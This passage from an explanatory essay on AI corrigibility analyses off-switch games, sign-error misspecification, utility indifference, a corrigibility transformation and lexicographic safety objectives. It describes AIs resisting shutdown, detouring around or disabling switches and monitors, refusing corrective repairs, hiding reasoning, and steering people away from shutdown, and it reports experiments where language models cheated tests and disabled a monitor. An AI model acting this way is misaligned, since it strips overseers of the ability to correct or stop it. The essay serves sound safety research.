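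People would also struggle to supply evidence as strong as a billion to one. If the owner's answers are wrong one time in ten, each "stop" changes the odds by a factor of nine, so she would need about ten independent objections to change them by a factor of a billion. Her objections are unlikely to be independent, because if she misread the first message she may well misread the next nine. An AI that attributes her first "stop" to a misunderstanding will learn little from the repetitions. How much people can change its mind depends on its model of their mistakes, which may be faulty.

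An AI can also lose its reason to ask long before its uncertainty reaches zero. In the earlier illustration with a perfect human, a question was worth only 0.2 at 99% confidence, so an AI that lost more than that by asking would not ask. This meets the sixth policy's condition that further guidance be worth less than the AI loses by getting it.

Gillen accepted that an AI which updates when people correct it behaves corrigibly for a time. He objected that it "stops being corrigible after some number of updates", whereas corrigibility should survive the designers' mistakes. The commenter thought this was impossible, because a rational agent whose mind people kept changing would eventually conclude that they were confused or insincere. The commenter also thought that people would keep their influence over a well-reasoning AI if they corrected it only with good reason. The commenter was willing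 to let such an AI eventually stop deferring, because by then it would judge human values at least as well as people could by correcting it.

### Whether losing deference would do any harm

An AI that has learned human values correctly might not need an off switch, and one that always deferred could do damage. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research directions, gives the example of a powerful AI that manages a city's electricity. If it shut down because one person told it to, many people might suffer or die. Arbital agrees that if a prior reliably led an AI to human values, building a safe superintelligence would only require building an AI with that prior. Its designers could then let it improve itself as fast as it could.

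The reply assumes that the AI will learn human values correctly. *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* argues that some value learners would converge on full alignment if they started close enough to it, so designers would not have to get everything right on the first attempt. Even if the AI did learn human values correctly, it could still be wrong about the world, and people might know a fact that it lacked.

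People also have to decide whether to keep the off switch without knowing whether the AI's learning went well. Suppose the same illustrative scores now measure outcomes by human values. An AI with the right target scores 0.95, one with a badly wrong target scores 0, and shutting either one down scores 0.7.

| | Right target | Badly wrong target |
|---|---|---|
| AI resists shutdown | 0.95 | 0 |
| AI accepts shutdown, and people press only when the target is wrong | 0.95 | 0.7 |

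People with perfect judgement lose nothing by keeping the off switch, and it can still be worth having when poor judgement makes them lose something. Suppose they wrongly shut down a good AI 10% of the time and shut down a bad one only half the time. An AI that accepts shutdown then scores 0.925 if its target is right and 0.35 if it is wrong. On average, it does better than one that resists when the chance of a wrong target is above about 7%.

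Gillen's essay gives reasons to think people would have trouble ruling out a chance of that size. He compares AI development to building a cargo ship that engineers can test only on a lake. They can fix every leak they see, but the tests don't show what ten years of rust and an ocean storm will do. Similarly, developers can train an AI until its visible faults disappear without knowing whether they have removed the cause or taught the AI to pass the tests. He argues that if a very capable AI discovered that it would rather not be corrigible, it could behave well whenever it thought someone was testing it.

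One of Gillen's examples comes close to full updating. A person may behave well by seeking the approval of an imagined mentor, but she consults him only when she thinks he knows more than she does, and eventually she stops consulting him. Another commenter asked whether an AI might notice such a change and report it. Gillen agreed that it might in this case, because its view of how much its overseer knows could shift gradually. People might therefore get some warning, though it would come from the AI whose deference was fading.

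The switch is also less useful because it is hard to judge the AI from outside. If people catch a badly wrong target only one time in twenty, and still press the switch mistakenly 10% of the time, the chance of a wrong target has to exceed about 42% before an AI that accepts shutdown does better than one that resists it. People who can't detect a hidden fault can't assume there isn't one, but they also may not know when to press the switch. Gillen would like developers to stop and build systems whose beliefs and desires they can inspect.

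### Whether the AI would respect a wish for control

An AI that has finished learning might also keep deferring because most people want to be able to switch off a machine more powerful than they are. An AI that had learned their values would know this, and might conclude that overriding them would be bad for that reason alone. Its deference would then rest on knowledge of what people want, so further learning would not weaken it.

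In the running example, the AI accepts shutdown if overriding people reduces its score by more than 0.25. Suppose its target includes people's wish for control. If that wish is worth 0.3 to them, resisting scores 0.65 and the AI accepts shutdown. If it is worth only 0.1, resisting scores 0.85 and the AI overrides them, believing they will gain more than they lose. The AI therefore accepts shutdown when people value control enough and it has learned that they do. The wish would guarantee obedience in every case only if it outweighed everything else the AI could offer.

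This reply would work for some AIs with badly wrong targets, if they were right about this one wish. Christiano's point that an AI can easily tell when someone wants it off makes that more plausible. But the AI would have to learn both that people want the switch to work and that they want to decide freely whether to use it. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that an AI with a correctly specified concern for human welfare would not destroy people, but could still manage them so that they never used their power to override it. They might stay healthy and content, and the switch might still work, but the AI would have made sure that nobody wanted to press it.

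The AI's target would therefore have to distinguish legitimate influence, such as doing its job well or pointing out a mistake, from manipulation. A critic could say that this concedes the original point, because if respect for people's control is part of human values, designers who have trouble specifying it for an AI that maximises utility will have the same trouble specifying human values. A defender could answer that it may be easier to point an AI at what people want than to write down everything they want, including respect for their control. This is Russell's square-root argument again, and it depends on someone finding a rule that works.

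### Which conclusions need a wrong final target

An AI may resist shutdown whether or not its target is right. It only has to expect that it would serve that target better than people would after switching it off, even with the losses from resisting. The arguments about foresight and unobservable values also don't require the target to be wrong.

A wrong target does make the conflict harder to avoid. In the example, people score 0.7 partly because they are less capable than the AI and partly because their goals differ from its target. If the target is right, only the difference in capability remains, and people could close it by building an equally capable replacement. The AI would then lose little by shutting down. If the target is wrong, the AI has more reason to resist shutdown when its makers know how to build a better replacement, because that replacement would pursue human values more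 effectively and move the world further from the AI's target.

Resistance is harmful overall only if the AI is wrong about something important, whether its target or the facts, or if people value their control more than the AI accounts for. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* includes a proof that corrigibility and net benefit to humans are logically independent, so neither guarantees the other. Russell's AI that delivers 99.9% of the possible value is an example. It might refuse to shut down, as Alexander rightly says, but Russell is also right that people would probably be better off with it than without it.

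Nor does every wrong target lead to a fight. Arbital lists several exceptions:

- The best achievable outcome may be the same by the AI's target and by human values, even if the two disagree about lesser outcomes.
- The AI may have a limited task, so it doesn't care what people do with everything outside it.
- It may expect its preferred outcome to be good enough that people won't oppose it.
- The two best outcomes may be so close that a fight would lose more than it gained.

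These exceptions depend on how much value is at stake between the two targets, and a small design error can greatly change that amount. Russell's 0.1% measures value lost, whereas Yudkowsky's missing line of code may be a tiny part of the program and still ruin the result. *The Specification Trap* (2025) raises the more basic doubt that assistance games can't represent the possibility that people have no utility function to learn.

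## What happens when the AI's model of human values is wrong

An AI can learn about its objective only by comparing the hypotheses its designers gave it. Suppose the insurance assistant starts out 99% confident that its owner would be glad if it cancelled the policy, when in fact she would be upset. The truth is among its hypotheses, and it correctly judges that she is nine times as likely to say "stop" if she would be upset as if she would be glad. Two independent objections lower its confidence to 55%. Cancelling then has an expected value of −3.5, so the assistant defers.

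Now suppose the assistant's designers wrongly assumed that she says "stop" to half of all proposals, however she feels about them. Her "stop" is then equally likely under both hypotheses, so the assistant stays at 99% however often she says it. This is called misspecification, an error in the AI's prior, or in its model of how human behaviour reflects human values, that learning within that model cannot correct. The paperclip AI in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* has an error in its prior, so it can learn that humanity's favourite colour is red but not that people don't want the paperclips.

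Some wrong models of human values lead an AI to treat evidence against its beliefs as support for them. In a comment on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Gleave imagines an AI convinced that a woman loves vanilla ice cream. When she begs for chocolate, the AI attributes this to a bias against admitting to plain tastes. If it also believes that vanilla lovers protest more than other people do, each protest makes it more confident that she loves vanilla.

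### A game with a sign error

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) uses a series of games to test how such errors affect the off-switch result. In the simplest game, the AI chooses between a safe option, worth 1 to the human, and a risky one, worth 2 if a parameter θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The two values of θ are equally likely, and only the human knows which is correct. She orders one of the options, and the AI decides whether to comply. It assumes that she gives the best order more than 99% of the time and otherwise picks at random.

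An AI with the right reward function serves the human well. When she orders the risky option, it concludes that θ is almost certainly 0, and when she orders the safe one, it concludes that θ is almost certainly 1. It obeys both times, and she gets an average reward of 1.5.

But there is a 10% chance that the programmers have put a plus where the minus should be. The faulty AI believes the risky option is worth 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54, and both are better than the safe option's 1. It has the correct prior over θ and knows that it is uncertain, but nothing it could learn about θ would change its choice. It also learns nothing about θ from her orders, because its model implies that a sensible person would always order the risky option. It therefore treats an order to take the safe one as a mistake, equally likely whether θ is 0 or 1.

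The sign error matters only when θ is 1, which is half the time, so there is a 5% chance of losing 50. That contributes −2.5 to the value of the game. The other 95% of cases can contribute at most 1.9, because the human never gets more than 2, so she loses on average whatever she does. If she gives the best possible orders, she averages 1.5 with a sound AI and −24 with a faulty one, which makes the game worth −1.05.

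### Adding an off switch

Carey then puts an off switch halfway along the risky path, where shutting down is worth 0. If the AI judges for itself whether to obey a shutdown order, the faulty AI still expects 2 or 54 from carrying on, so the value of the game stays at −1.05.

This doesn't contradict the off-switch theorem, because the faulty AI assigns zero probability to its action being bad. Milli and colleagues prove a theorem that an AI's departures from orders never lower the expected reward. Carey makes the related point that this theorem holds only if the AI's beliefs about θ are correct given what it has seen.

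If the programmers instead hard-code the AI to shut down on command, the human can win again. Carey has her order the safe option and then, if the AI turns up at the halfway point anyway, order it to shut down. A sound AI earns her 1 and a faulty one 0, so this is worth 0.9. (She can do better by ordering the risky option when θ is 0 and letting either AI finish it, which brings the value to 1.45.)

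The gain disappears if the AI has a second route to the risky option that avoids the halfway point, where she could press the switch. The faulty AI takes this route even if it has no other advantage, because as far as it can tell, she would only press the switch by mistake. A sound AI would keep to the route with the switch, because her first order might have been the mistake and a second chance to stop the AI could save her from losing 50.

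Designers could try rewarding the AI for shutting down. The published version of *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) sets this reward at 100, more than either the faulty AI or the sound one can get in any other way. Both then shut down, and the human gets 0. Carey also tries a simple form of utility indifference, in which the reward for shutting down exactly equals what the AI would expect from carrying on once it has reached the switch. The outcome then depends on a very small difference in reward. If taking a detour around the switch lowers the AI's reward by 0.01, it goes past the switch and obeys it, but if the detour raises its reward by 0.01, perhaps because it can reuse the parts of the switch, it takes the detour.

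| Design | What the faulty AI does | Value to the human | 2015 requirement broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| No switch | Takes the risky option | −1.05 at best | Comparison only |
| Switch it may ignore | Ignores it | −1.05 at best | Shut down when someone presses the button |
| Hard-coded switch, no detour | Shuts down | 0.9 with Carey's orders | None it can act on |
| Hard-coded switch, free detour | Avoids the switch | −1.05 at best | Don't prevent the press; build only successors that obey |
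| As above, with 100 for shutting down | Shuts down, as a sound AI also does | 0 | Don't cause the press |
| Compensated shutdown, detour costs 0.01 | Shuts down | 0.9 with Carey's orders | None it gains by breaking |
| Compensated shutdown, detour earns 0.01 | Avoids the switch | −1.05 at best | Don't prevent the press; build only successors that obey |

The requirement about successors is relevant here because an agent that takes the detour effectively becomes an agent without a switch. An AI that could remove its own shutdown mechanism, or build a copy without one, would face the same choice.

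### How much has to be right

A sign error is easy to analyse, but Carey argues that a wrong prior would do the same damage and that a badly chosen discount rate could cause related trouble. The off-switch theorem would protect people only if the AI were uncertain about everything that could matter. No computer can reason exactly over all possible worlds and values, so designers will rely on shortcuts. Those shortcuts would have to be free of bugs and leave the AI able to learn what matters in situations nobody has yet met.

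Milli and colleagues proposed a trial period in which the AI obeys the human and tests its model against her orders. Carey describes an AI that would pass this test and still go wrong. In every round the human picks the better of two actions, but the AI's model treats the two as one, so it predicts her choice perfectly. When the trial ends and the AI starts acting for itself, it performs the worse version whenever it takes that action. If the better version is shutting down, the AI never shuts down after the trial. An assistant that didn't distinguish suspending a policy from cancelling it could make the same kind of mistake.

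Carey concludes that a shutdown button should work even when everything else has failed, because that is when people need it. He wants a small module that can override the rest of the system and whose code is simple enough for people to verify. Even if the AI's prior, reward function and list of actions are wrong, it should have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and a slight incentive to keep it. In *New paper*, the post that announced his results, MIRI likewise argues that an AI that learns its utility function still needs further lines of defence.

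Carey thinks assistance games could describe such a system, but he doesn't supply one. His own games show the difficulty, because the hard-coded switch worked perfectly only until the AI found a way around it.

### Replies from the other side

Gleave accepts that misspecification is a problem. He replies that any method can fail if people implement it wrongly, although some are more fragile than others. For example, a hard-coded switch can also have a bug.

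The critics' best answer is that a safeguard is more reliable when fewer parts have to work. Suppose each part of an AI had an independent 1% chance of a critical error. A safeguard that needed 50 parts to be right would fail about 40% of the time, while one that needed only a single module would fail 1% of the time. These invented figures overstate the module's reliability, though, because it protects people only while the AI leaves it alone, which depends on the other 49 parts.

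Gleave adds that, to his knowledge, the researchers who developed assistance games never believed they had solved corrigibility under Carey's assumptions. The original paper supports this, since Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left misspecification to future work and suggested looking for AI policies that work across a class of human policies. But they also expected their core insight, that an AI should be uncertain about the quality of its actions, to carry over to more complex settings. Carey's games are a fair test of that expectation, though they don't contradict the theorem.

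A more constructive reply is to give the AI more hypotheses, which works very well in Carey's game. Suppose the faulty AI gave a probability of just 1% to the reward function with the minus sign, and assumed that the human orders at random 1% of the time. If the plus sign is right, she would order a shutdown only by accident, about once in 300 times. If the minus sign is right and θ is 1, she would almost always order one. A single shutdown order therefore raises the probability that the AI is heading for −50 from 0.5% to about 60%. The AI then estimates that carrying on is worth about −19, so it stops. With these figures, it would stop even if it had initially given the minus sign a probability of only 0.4%.

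Commenters on Freedman and Gleave's post mention other standard remedies, including models that grow more complex as data comes in and "safe Bayes", which gives each observation less weight in case the model is wrong. Giving evidence less weight would slow the first AI's growing overconfidence that the human wants vanilla, but it wouldn't help the AI with the sign error, which already gives the human's orders no weight.

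One of the post's authors also suggests that the AI keep several models of the human, or use methods that need no model of how values produce behaviour. It seems impossible to this author to remove every error from a single model without simulating human minds.

But an extra model of the owner can lead an AI to dismiss her objections as easily as it can correct a mistake. Suppose the insurance assistant, again 99% confident that its owner would be glad, gives 90% to its usual model of her and 10% to a rival. In the rival model she refuses what she would enjoy, saying "stop" nine times in ten when she would be glad and one time in ten when she would be upset. Two independent objections were enough to convince the assistant when it had only the usual model, but with both models no number of objections is enough. A long run of objections fits "upset, and means it" exactly as well as "glad, but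 always refuses", and the assistant's prior gives the second combination eleven times the weight of the first. Its confidence that she would be glad settles at about 92%, and it cancels the policy. To tell the two combinations apart, it would need another kind of evidence, such as how she reacts when a policy lapses. Adding hypotheses helps if they include the truth and the AI can get evidence that distinguishes the truth from its rivals.

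### Correcting the beliefs but not the rule

A more fundamental objection is that an assistance game lets people correct the AI's beliefs about its objective, but not the way it forms them. A commenter on Freedman and Gleave's post raised this objection and called the ability to correct those beliefs "object-level corrigibility". The commenter wanted "corrigibility at arbitrary meta-levels", so that people could also correct the rule for learning, the rule for revising that rule, and so on.

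A defender could answer that changing the learning rule is another action of uncertain value, so the AI can ask people about it as it would about any other. This works if the AI's present model allows that people might know better about the rule. The model of Carey's faulty AI doesn't allow this. If the programmers find the plus sign and offer to replace it, the AI will compare the results using its current reward function. It expects an average of 28 from the risky option. After the repair, it would take that option only when θ is 0 and the safe one otherwise. Its current function scores those choices at 2 and 1, an average of 1.5. The AI therefore has a strong reason to refuse the repair, and the programmers' request gives it no evidence that it should accept.

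Designers can make the AI uncertain about the sign in advance, as above, and it will then welcome a correction to the sign. They can also make it uncertain about how often people err, or about which actions belong together. Each addition protects against the error it describes. But some rule still has to combine these uncertainties, and the AI will use that rule to judge any proposal to change it.

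*The Specification Trap* extends the objection to concepts. Its author, Austin Spizzirri, imagines an AI that learned to obtain users' consent when consent meant explicit approval. Later it becomes so close to its users that they approve things they would otherwise have refused. The AI has more approvals than ever to learn from, but its concept of consent doesn't distinguish free approval from approval won through rapport. Spizzirri concludes that updating changes the content of an AI's values but not the framework in which it represents them. His argument is philosophical, and he concedes that a fixed method nobody has yet thought of might escape it.

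The commenter thought Bayesian value uncertainty might turn out to be a step in the wrong direction, but found it hard to say. Nobody in the exchange offered a mathematical account of correction at every level, and the commenter doubted that engineers could easily build such correction into a system based on deep learning. The commenter identified something that assistance games lack, but did not show that any rival design has it.

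### How likely such errors are

Carey chose the 10% chance of a sign error as an example and doesn't present it as an estimate. If the chance is q, the game without an effective switch is worth at most 1.5 − 25.5q, which is negative only when q is above about 5.9%. With a hard-coded switch that the AI can't avoid, the game is worth at most 1.5 − 0.5q.

| Chance of the error | Switch the AI may ignore | Switch it must obey | Gain |
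|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1.05 | 1.45 | 2.50 |
| 1% | 1.245 | 1.495 | 0.25 |
| 0.1% | 1.4745 | 1.4995 | 0.025 |

If such errors are rare, running a value-learning AI is worthwhile even without a reliable switch, as its defenders would say. The switch is still worth 25q, so the critics' case for having one never quite disappears. That case weakens in proportion as q falls and strengthens as the possible loss grows. If the possible loss were 5,000 instead of 50, the expected value of the game without an effective switch would turn negative at an error rate of about 0.06%.

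Testing favours the defenders when errors show up often. In Carey's game, a faulty AI's error is visible whenever θ is 1. One clean trial in a harmless simulation reduces the chance of a fault from 10% to about 5.3%, already below the break-even point, and five reduce it to about 0.3%. If the error instead matters in one case in a thousand but does 500 times as much damage, the expected harm is the same, but a hundred clean trials reduce the chance of a fault only to about 9.1%. Carey's argument is strongest for these rare, severe errors, which stay hidden until the AI meets conditions that its designers didn't test.

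Laidlaw and colleagues found in their Minecraft experiments that errors in models of people, at least, are common, but nobody has measured how often such errors would lead a more capable system to ignore a shutdown order. The AI can't estimate this itself, because in Carey's games an AI that works correctly and a faulty one are equally certain that their reward function is correct.

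## Whether acceptance of correction can be built without relying on uncertainty

Uncertainty-based deference ends when the AI becomes confident enough, whether or not its confidence is justified. To get strict corrigibility, a designer has to give the AI a reason to accept correction that does not depend on who it thinks is right. Some designs cancel out whatever the AI would lose by being corrected, and others rank obedience above everything else it wants. Like value uncertainty, these designs should still work when the AI is far more capable than its overseers, and people should be able to fix a mistake in the part that makes the AI defer.

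### Utility indifference

Soares and colleagues needed carrying on and shutting down to be worth exactly the same to an agent. Utility indifference does this with a compensating term, θ. The agent scores U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S + θ if somebody does, where

θ = (expected U_N if nobody presses) − (expected U_S if somebody presses)

The agent calculates θ separately for each possible action. If carrying on is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 2, θ is 8, which raises the value of shutting down to 10. The probability of a press then doesn't affect the expected value, so the agent gains nothing by preventing or causing one. After a press, θ is fixed, so the agent maximizes U_S by shutting down.

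The first expectation in θ has to be what U_N would have been on average if something had blocked the press, rather than the average of U_N over the cases in which nobody happens to press. Suppose a project is equally likely to succeed, which is worth 10, or fail, which is worth 0. If θ uses the average over unpressed cases, the agent can rig the button so that a failure sets it off. All the unpressed cases are then successes, so when the project fails the agent is compensated as if it had succeeded, and its expected score rises from 5 to 10. If θ uses the blocked-press value instead, rigging the button gains nothing, because the project would still have failed half the time.

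Even with this repair, the agent plans as though nobody will press the shutdown button. Suppose it can build something in two ways. The careful method is worth 10 and leaves the site safe if work stops. The fast method is worth 10.1, but the building collapses if the agent shuts down halfway through. However low the collapse scores under U_S, θ increases to compensate, so the agent chooses the fast method even when a press is almost certain.

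An indifferent agent also has no reason to repair a broken shutdown button or to build successors that obey one, so it will do neither if they take any effort. Soares and colleagues criticised the proposal for giving the agent no incentive to pass on shutdown behaviour. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* makes the same criticism and adds that indifference does not make an agent honest.

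The problem gets worse as agents become more capable. In Carey's games, the agent took a detour around the switch for a gain of 0.01, and a more capable agent will find more detours of that kind. A mistake in θ is also hard to correct. If the programmers set θ too low, the agent loses by shutting down, so it will resist the shutdown they need in order to raise θ.

### Paying the AI as if it had refused

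Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, takes a related approach, but lets the AI refuse corrections. The method converts an existing goal into a corrigible one in three steps:

1. Each action now includes a choice to accept or refuse any update that arrives while the AI carries it out. An update can be a shutdown or a new goal. Refusing is free, so the AI has no reason to pay for another way of preventing updates, such as disabling a button.
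2. The AI predicts how much total reward each action would bring under the original goal if it refused all updates.
3. It receives that prediction as its reward at once, whether it accepts or refuses, plus a small bonus δ for accepting. It cares about nothing beyond this immediate reward.

The reward for an action a is therefore Q(a, refuse) + δ if the AI accepts updates and Q(a, refuse) if it does not, where Q is the prediction from the second step. In the earlier coffee robot example, delivering the coffee is worth 10, there is a 10% chance of a shutdown request on the way, and disabling the switch first causes a delay that loses 0.5. Let δ be 1.

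| Robot's choice | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go directly, accept shutdown | 9 | 11 |
| Disable the switch first, refuse shutdown | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Disable the switch first, accept shutdown | 9.5 | 10.5 |

Both robots go directly, but the original would ignore the request, while the transformed robot accepts it. The transformed robot is strictly corrigible, at least for updates that reach it, because its opinion of the request does not enter the calculation. It would accept even if it were certain that the person was making a mistake.

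Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible and performs as well as the original until the first update request. No other corrigible goal does better when judged by the original goal. The AI also has no incentive to tamper with its reward, because it receives the reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so any tampering would come too late to help.

The proofs assume that the original goal places no value on which goal the AI has, that an action has the same effects whatever the AI's goal is, and that updates arrive through channels the developers have designated. Here, an AI is "corrigible" in the narrow sense that guaranteeing its goal would survive every update would never change which actions are best.

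An AI can meet this definition and still destroy its off switch. Suppose the coffee robot could use parts of the switch to speed up its trip, so that disabling the switch first was worth 10.1 instead of 9.5. The transformed robot would get 11.1 for disabling the switch and accepting shutdown, compared with 11 for going directly. It would therefore disable the switch to get the coffee faster, and nobody could then send the shutdown request it was willing to accept. Hudson acknowledges that an AI may block shutdown as a side effect, and advises developers to ensure that disrupting the update system sets back the AI's goals at least slightly. That is difficult if the AI knows more ways to benefit from disrupting the system than the developers do.

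Successor agents raise a similar problem. An extended version of the method penalises actions that create incorrigible agents, but it assumes the developers have a list of those actions. Hudson suggests that, for now, the list could consist of training a neural network on an incorrigible goal.

Design mistakes are easier to correct under the transformation than under utility indifference. An accepted update can replace the whole goal, including the bonus and the prediction rule, so developers can repair almost anything as long as the AI accepts updates. They can't use an update to repair a failure of acceptance. If they gave δ the wrong sign, the AI would refuse the update that corrected it. If they left a channel off the list, the AI would be free to block that channel, and they could add it only through a channel already on the list.

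### Testing the transformation

In Hudson's first experiment, a simulated agent had to cross two tiles to reach its target. Each tile shut the agent down 90% of the time unless it had pushed a button to disable that tile. Only one tile was a designated channel, and the agent was meant to accept shutdown from that tile and disable the other.

With both tiles active, the transformed agent accepted shutdown from the designated tile in 89% of 64 training runs, close to the maximum possible. An ordinary agent did so in 6%, and a large reward for shutting down raised this only to 9%. Agents that could not refuse shutdown never accepted it, and in 62.5% of runs they disabled the designated tile. These agents, which learned by trial and error, showed the same weakness as the hard-coded switch in Carey's games.

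A second experiment tested changes to the agent's goal. The agent gathered fruit, and picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update that made it stop picking unripe fruit. The ordinary agent learned to refuse these updates. The transformed agent refused almost none, and it accepted an update in 95% to 98% of test runs. Agents that received a large reward for accepting updates also refused almost none. But when fruit was scarce, they picked less of the supervised fruit, so they received fewer updates and accepted an update in only 74% of runs.

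Hudson also tested three language models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo, on 64 programming problems whose tests they could pass only by cheating. In the prompt, Hudson told the models to cheat and said that a monitor was reading their reasoning and would stop their code from running if it detected the plan.

| | No way to disable the monitor | Could disable the monitor | Could disable it, with the transformed goal |
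|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated | 91.7% | 87.0% | 92.2% |
| Disabled the monitor | 0% | 73.4% | 1.0% |
| Tried to hide their reasoning | 16.2% | 17.3% | 0.1% |

The models behind these averages differed widely. When they could disable the monitor under the original goal, GLM-5-Turbo always did, while GPT-OSS-120B did so on about a third of the problems. Kimi-K2.5 made most of the attempts to hide reasoning.

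The fall from 73% to 1% may only reflect the models following a direct instruction. The original prompt told them to pass the tests without getting caught, while the transformed one told them to act as though they would disable the monitor, but without actually disabling it. The result shows that the models could understand and carry out the transformed goal, but not that training would give a model that goal. Hudson expects training to instil the goal more robustly than a prompt does, but leaves this for further experiments.

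### Ranking deference above the task

Where the transformation removes the AI's reason to resist, Aran Nayebi's design in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* outweighs it. The AI has five objectives, in descending order of importance:

- **Deference (U₁):** +1 for proposing an action and waiting for approval, −1 for acting or switching itself off without asking.
- **Access to the switch (U₂):** a penalty for changing the chance that the off switch works, compared with doing nothing.
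- **Truthfulness (U₃):** +1 if everything it says is true, −1 otherwise.
- **Low impact (U₄):** a penalty for changing what a varied set of other goals could achieve, again compared with doing nothing.
- **The task (U₅):** ordinary usefulness, between −B and B.

The AI maximises α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅. The weights decrease from α₁ to α₅ and leave gaps large enough that the task can never outbid the objectives above it:

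α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₄ > 2Bα₅/c

Here c is the smallest impact penalty that must still outweigh the task. If B is 20 and c is 0.1 for the insurance assistant, the weights 900, 700, 600, 500 and 1 satisfy all three conditions. By cancelling the policy without asking, the assistant would lose 1,800 on deference and gain at most 40 on the task. So it asks and accepts the answer, whether it is 70% or 99% confident that its owner would be glad of the cancellation.

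For a single round, Nayebi proves that an AI that maximises this sum perfectly will always leave the switch alone, tell the truth and wait for approval no matter how much it knows. The proof holds even when humans make mistakes or each side knows something the other doesn't, either of which can end deference based on uncertainty.

The human's welfare still depends on her judgement. The design benefits her on average if Carey and Everitt's vigilance and caution conditions also hold, so she has to know when to stop the AI. A far more capable AI might propose plans she can't assess, and although it must not lie, it could mislead her with true statements. Nayebi relies on the low-impact objective to block misleading statements that lead to irreversible outcomes, so that objective has to recognise them.

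A real AI would learn these objectives imperfectly. Nayebi shows that the chance of a failure in one round is at most C(ε₁ + 4ε₂), where ε₁ measures errors in planning and ε₂ measures errors in the learned objective. C depends on the gaps between the weights and is about 0.12 in the insurance example. If planning is perfect and ε₂ is 0.1, the bound is about 5%. If ε₂ is 2.2, the bound exceeds 100% and gives no guarantee, even though asking beats acting by 1,800 on deference alone. Wider gaps leave more room for error, but a larger weight also multiplies any error in its objective.

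The paper's abstract describes the errors as average (mean-squared) errors, but the theorem limits the largest error in any situation, including ones that never came up in training. A model can have a tiny average error and still be badly wrong in a rare case, as with the sign error that mattered only when θ was 1.

### Deference over many rounds

The guarantee for repeated decisions is much weaker. It holds only if the smallest gap in the design exceeds 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights, where γ is the discount factor and the sum counts the task's weight B times. The smallest gap is less than α₄, and the conditions on the weights make the sum more than 4.5α₄. So 9γ/(1 − γ) must be less than 1, which means γ must be below 0.1. The theorem covers only an AI that gives the next round less than a tenth of the weight it gives the present one.

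An AI that looks further ahead may resist shutdown so that it can go on deferring. Suppose the insurance assistant has a discount factor of 0.95 and expects its owner to switch it off for good. If it earns nothing for deference after shutdown, it loses about 3,000 once by disabling the switch, counting deference, access to the switch and impact. It can then "wait for approval" in every later round, for a discounted total of up to 19 × 900 = 17,100. The penalty doesn't recur, because the design compares each action with doing nothing at that step, and in later rounds the switch is already broken.

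Nayebi also bounds the gradual loss of control, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Over 100 rounds without a failure, the bound allows up to about a 99.9% chance of passing the halfway mark, so it rules out almost nothing. The guarantee that people benefit over many rounds applies only if every one of the AI's safe rounds is worth B, the most that any round can be worth.

The design is also hard to correct if something is wrong with the deference objective. The quantities that the low-impact objective protects include whether the AI's own values stay the same. If developers decide on their own to change those values, the AI has no reason to interfere, because blocking the change would also count as an impact. But suppose the AI discovers that its deference objective accepts approval typed by anyone, and reports this. Its developers would probably change the objective, which they would not have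 done without the report, so the AI would be penalized for reporting. The truthfulness objective doesn't require the AI to report the flaw, because staying silent is not lying. The 2015 definition requires an agent at least to tell its programmers about broken safety measures, and this design discourages the AI from doing so.

People also cannot rely on finding the error by inspection. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent, such as one that hackers have altered, will ever violate corrigibility. It is feasible to check whether an agent will do so within a limited number of steps.

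### Strict priority combined with uncertainty

When objectives are combined in a weighted sum, enough small gains on one can outweigh any fixed weight on another. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that shutdown needs a priority that no amount of task value can outweigh. They also argue that helping people well requires uncertainty about those people's values and the ability to represent preferences that don't rank every pair of options.

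The argument for incomplete preferences starts with a person who cares about two things she can't easily trade off. Suppose cancelling the insurance policy scores 10 for savings and 2 for security, while keeping it scores 0 and 10. If she gives savings a weight of w and security a weight of 1 − w, cancelling is worth 2 + 8w and keeping is worth 10 − 10w. She prefers to cancel when w is above about 0.44. If her weighting drifts around that value from day to day and the assistant forces her to choose, she will say "cancel" about half the time.

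An assistant that assumes she has one fixed utility function would see this as error. As in the original off-switch game, an AI that is certain of a person's utility function and thinks she makes mistakes never finds it best to defer to her. The assistant would therefore overrule a person who had made no mistake. Benavoli and colleagues point out that developers commonly train language models on forced choices of this kind. If she can instead answer that she can't compare the options, the assistant can learn both of her concerns, and no alternative to deferring is better on both. This result is weaker than the original theorem because the assistant may find acting and deferring incomparable, and then needs another rule to choose between them.

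Deference depended on uncertainty in 1,000 simulations by Benavoli and colleagues, in which an AI learned a person's utility function from 30 error-prone choices. An AI that kept only its best estimate of that function never deferred, while versions that tracked their uncertainty, even approximately, sometimes did.

For shutdown, one proposal is to give the AI a bonus for doing what the person has commanded, whether that is to shut down or to keep running. If the AI instead had a fixed preference for one of these, it would cause shutdowns or prevent them. But a finite bonus fails once there are enough tasks that the total difference between their best and worst outcomes can exceed it. In the insurance example that difference is 30 per task, so a bonus of 100 is enough for three tasks (at most 90) but not for four (up to 120). An infinite bonus would make all obedient plans equally good, so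 the AI could not choose among them.

The proposed solution is a lexicographic ordering, which works like alphabetical order. The AI first compares plans by whether they follow the shutdown command, and considers the task only when plans tie. No number of completed tasks can then justify disobedience, but the AI can still choose the most useful obedient plan. The ordering secures shutdown even if the AI is certain of everything, so uncertainty and incomplete preferences are needed only to improve its help with the task.

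But the model takes the person's command as given and assumes that preferences about the task are independent of preferences about shutdown. In practice, a shutdown usually ends the task. The AI can obey either command, so "keep running" and "shut down" tie on the first comparison, and the AI prefers to receive whichever is better for the task. It therefore has a reason to talk the person out of shutting it down. A more capable AI would be better at this, and would still count as perfectly obedient under the ordering.

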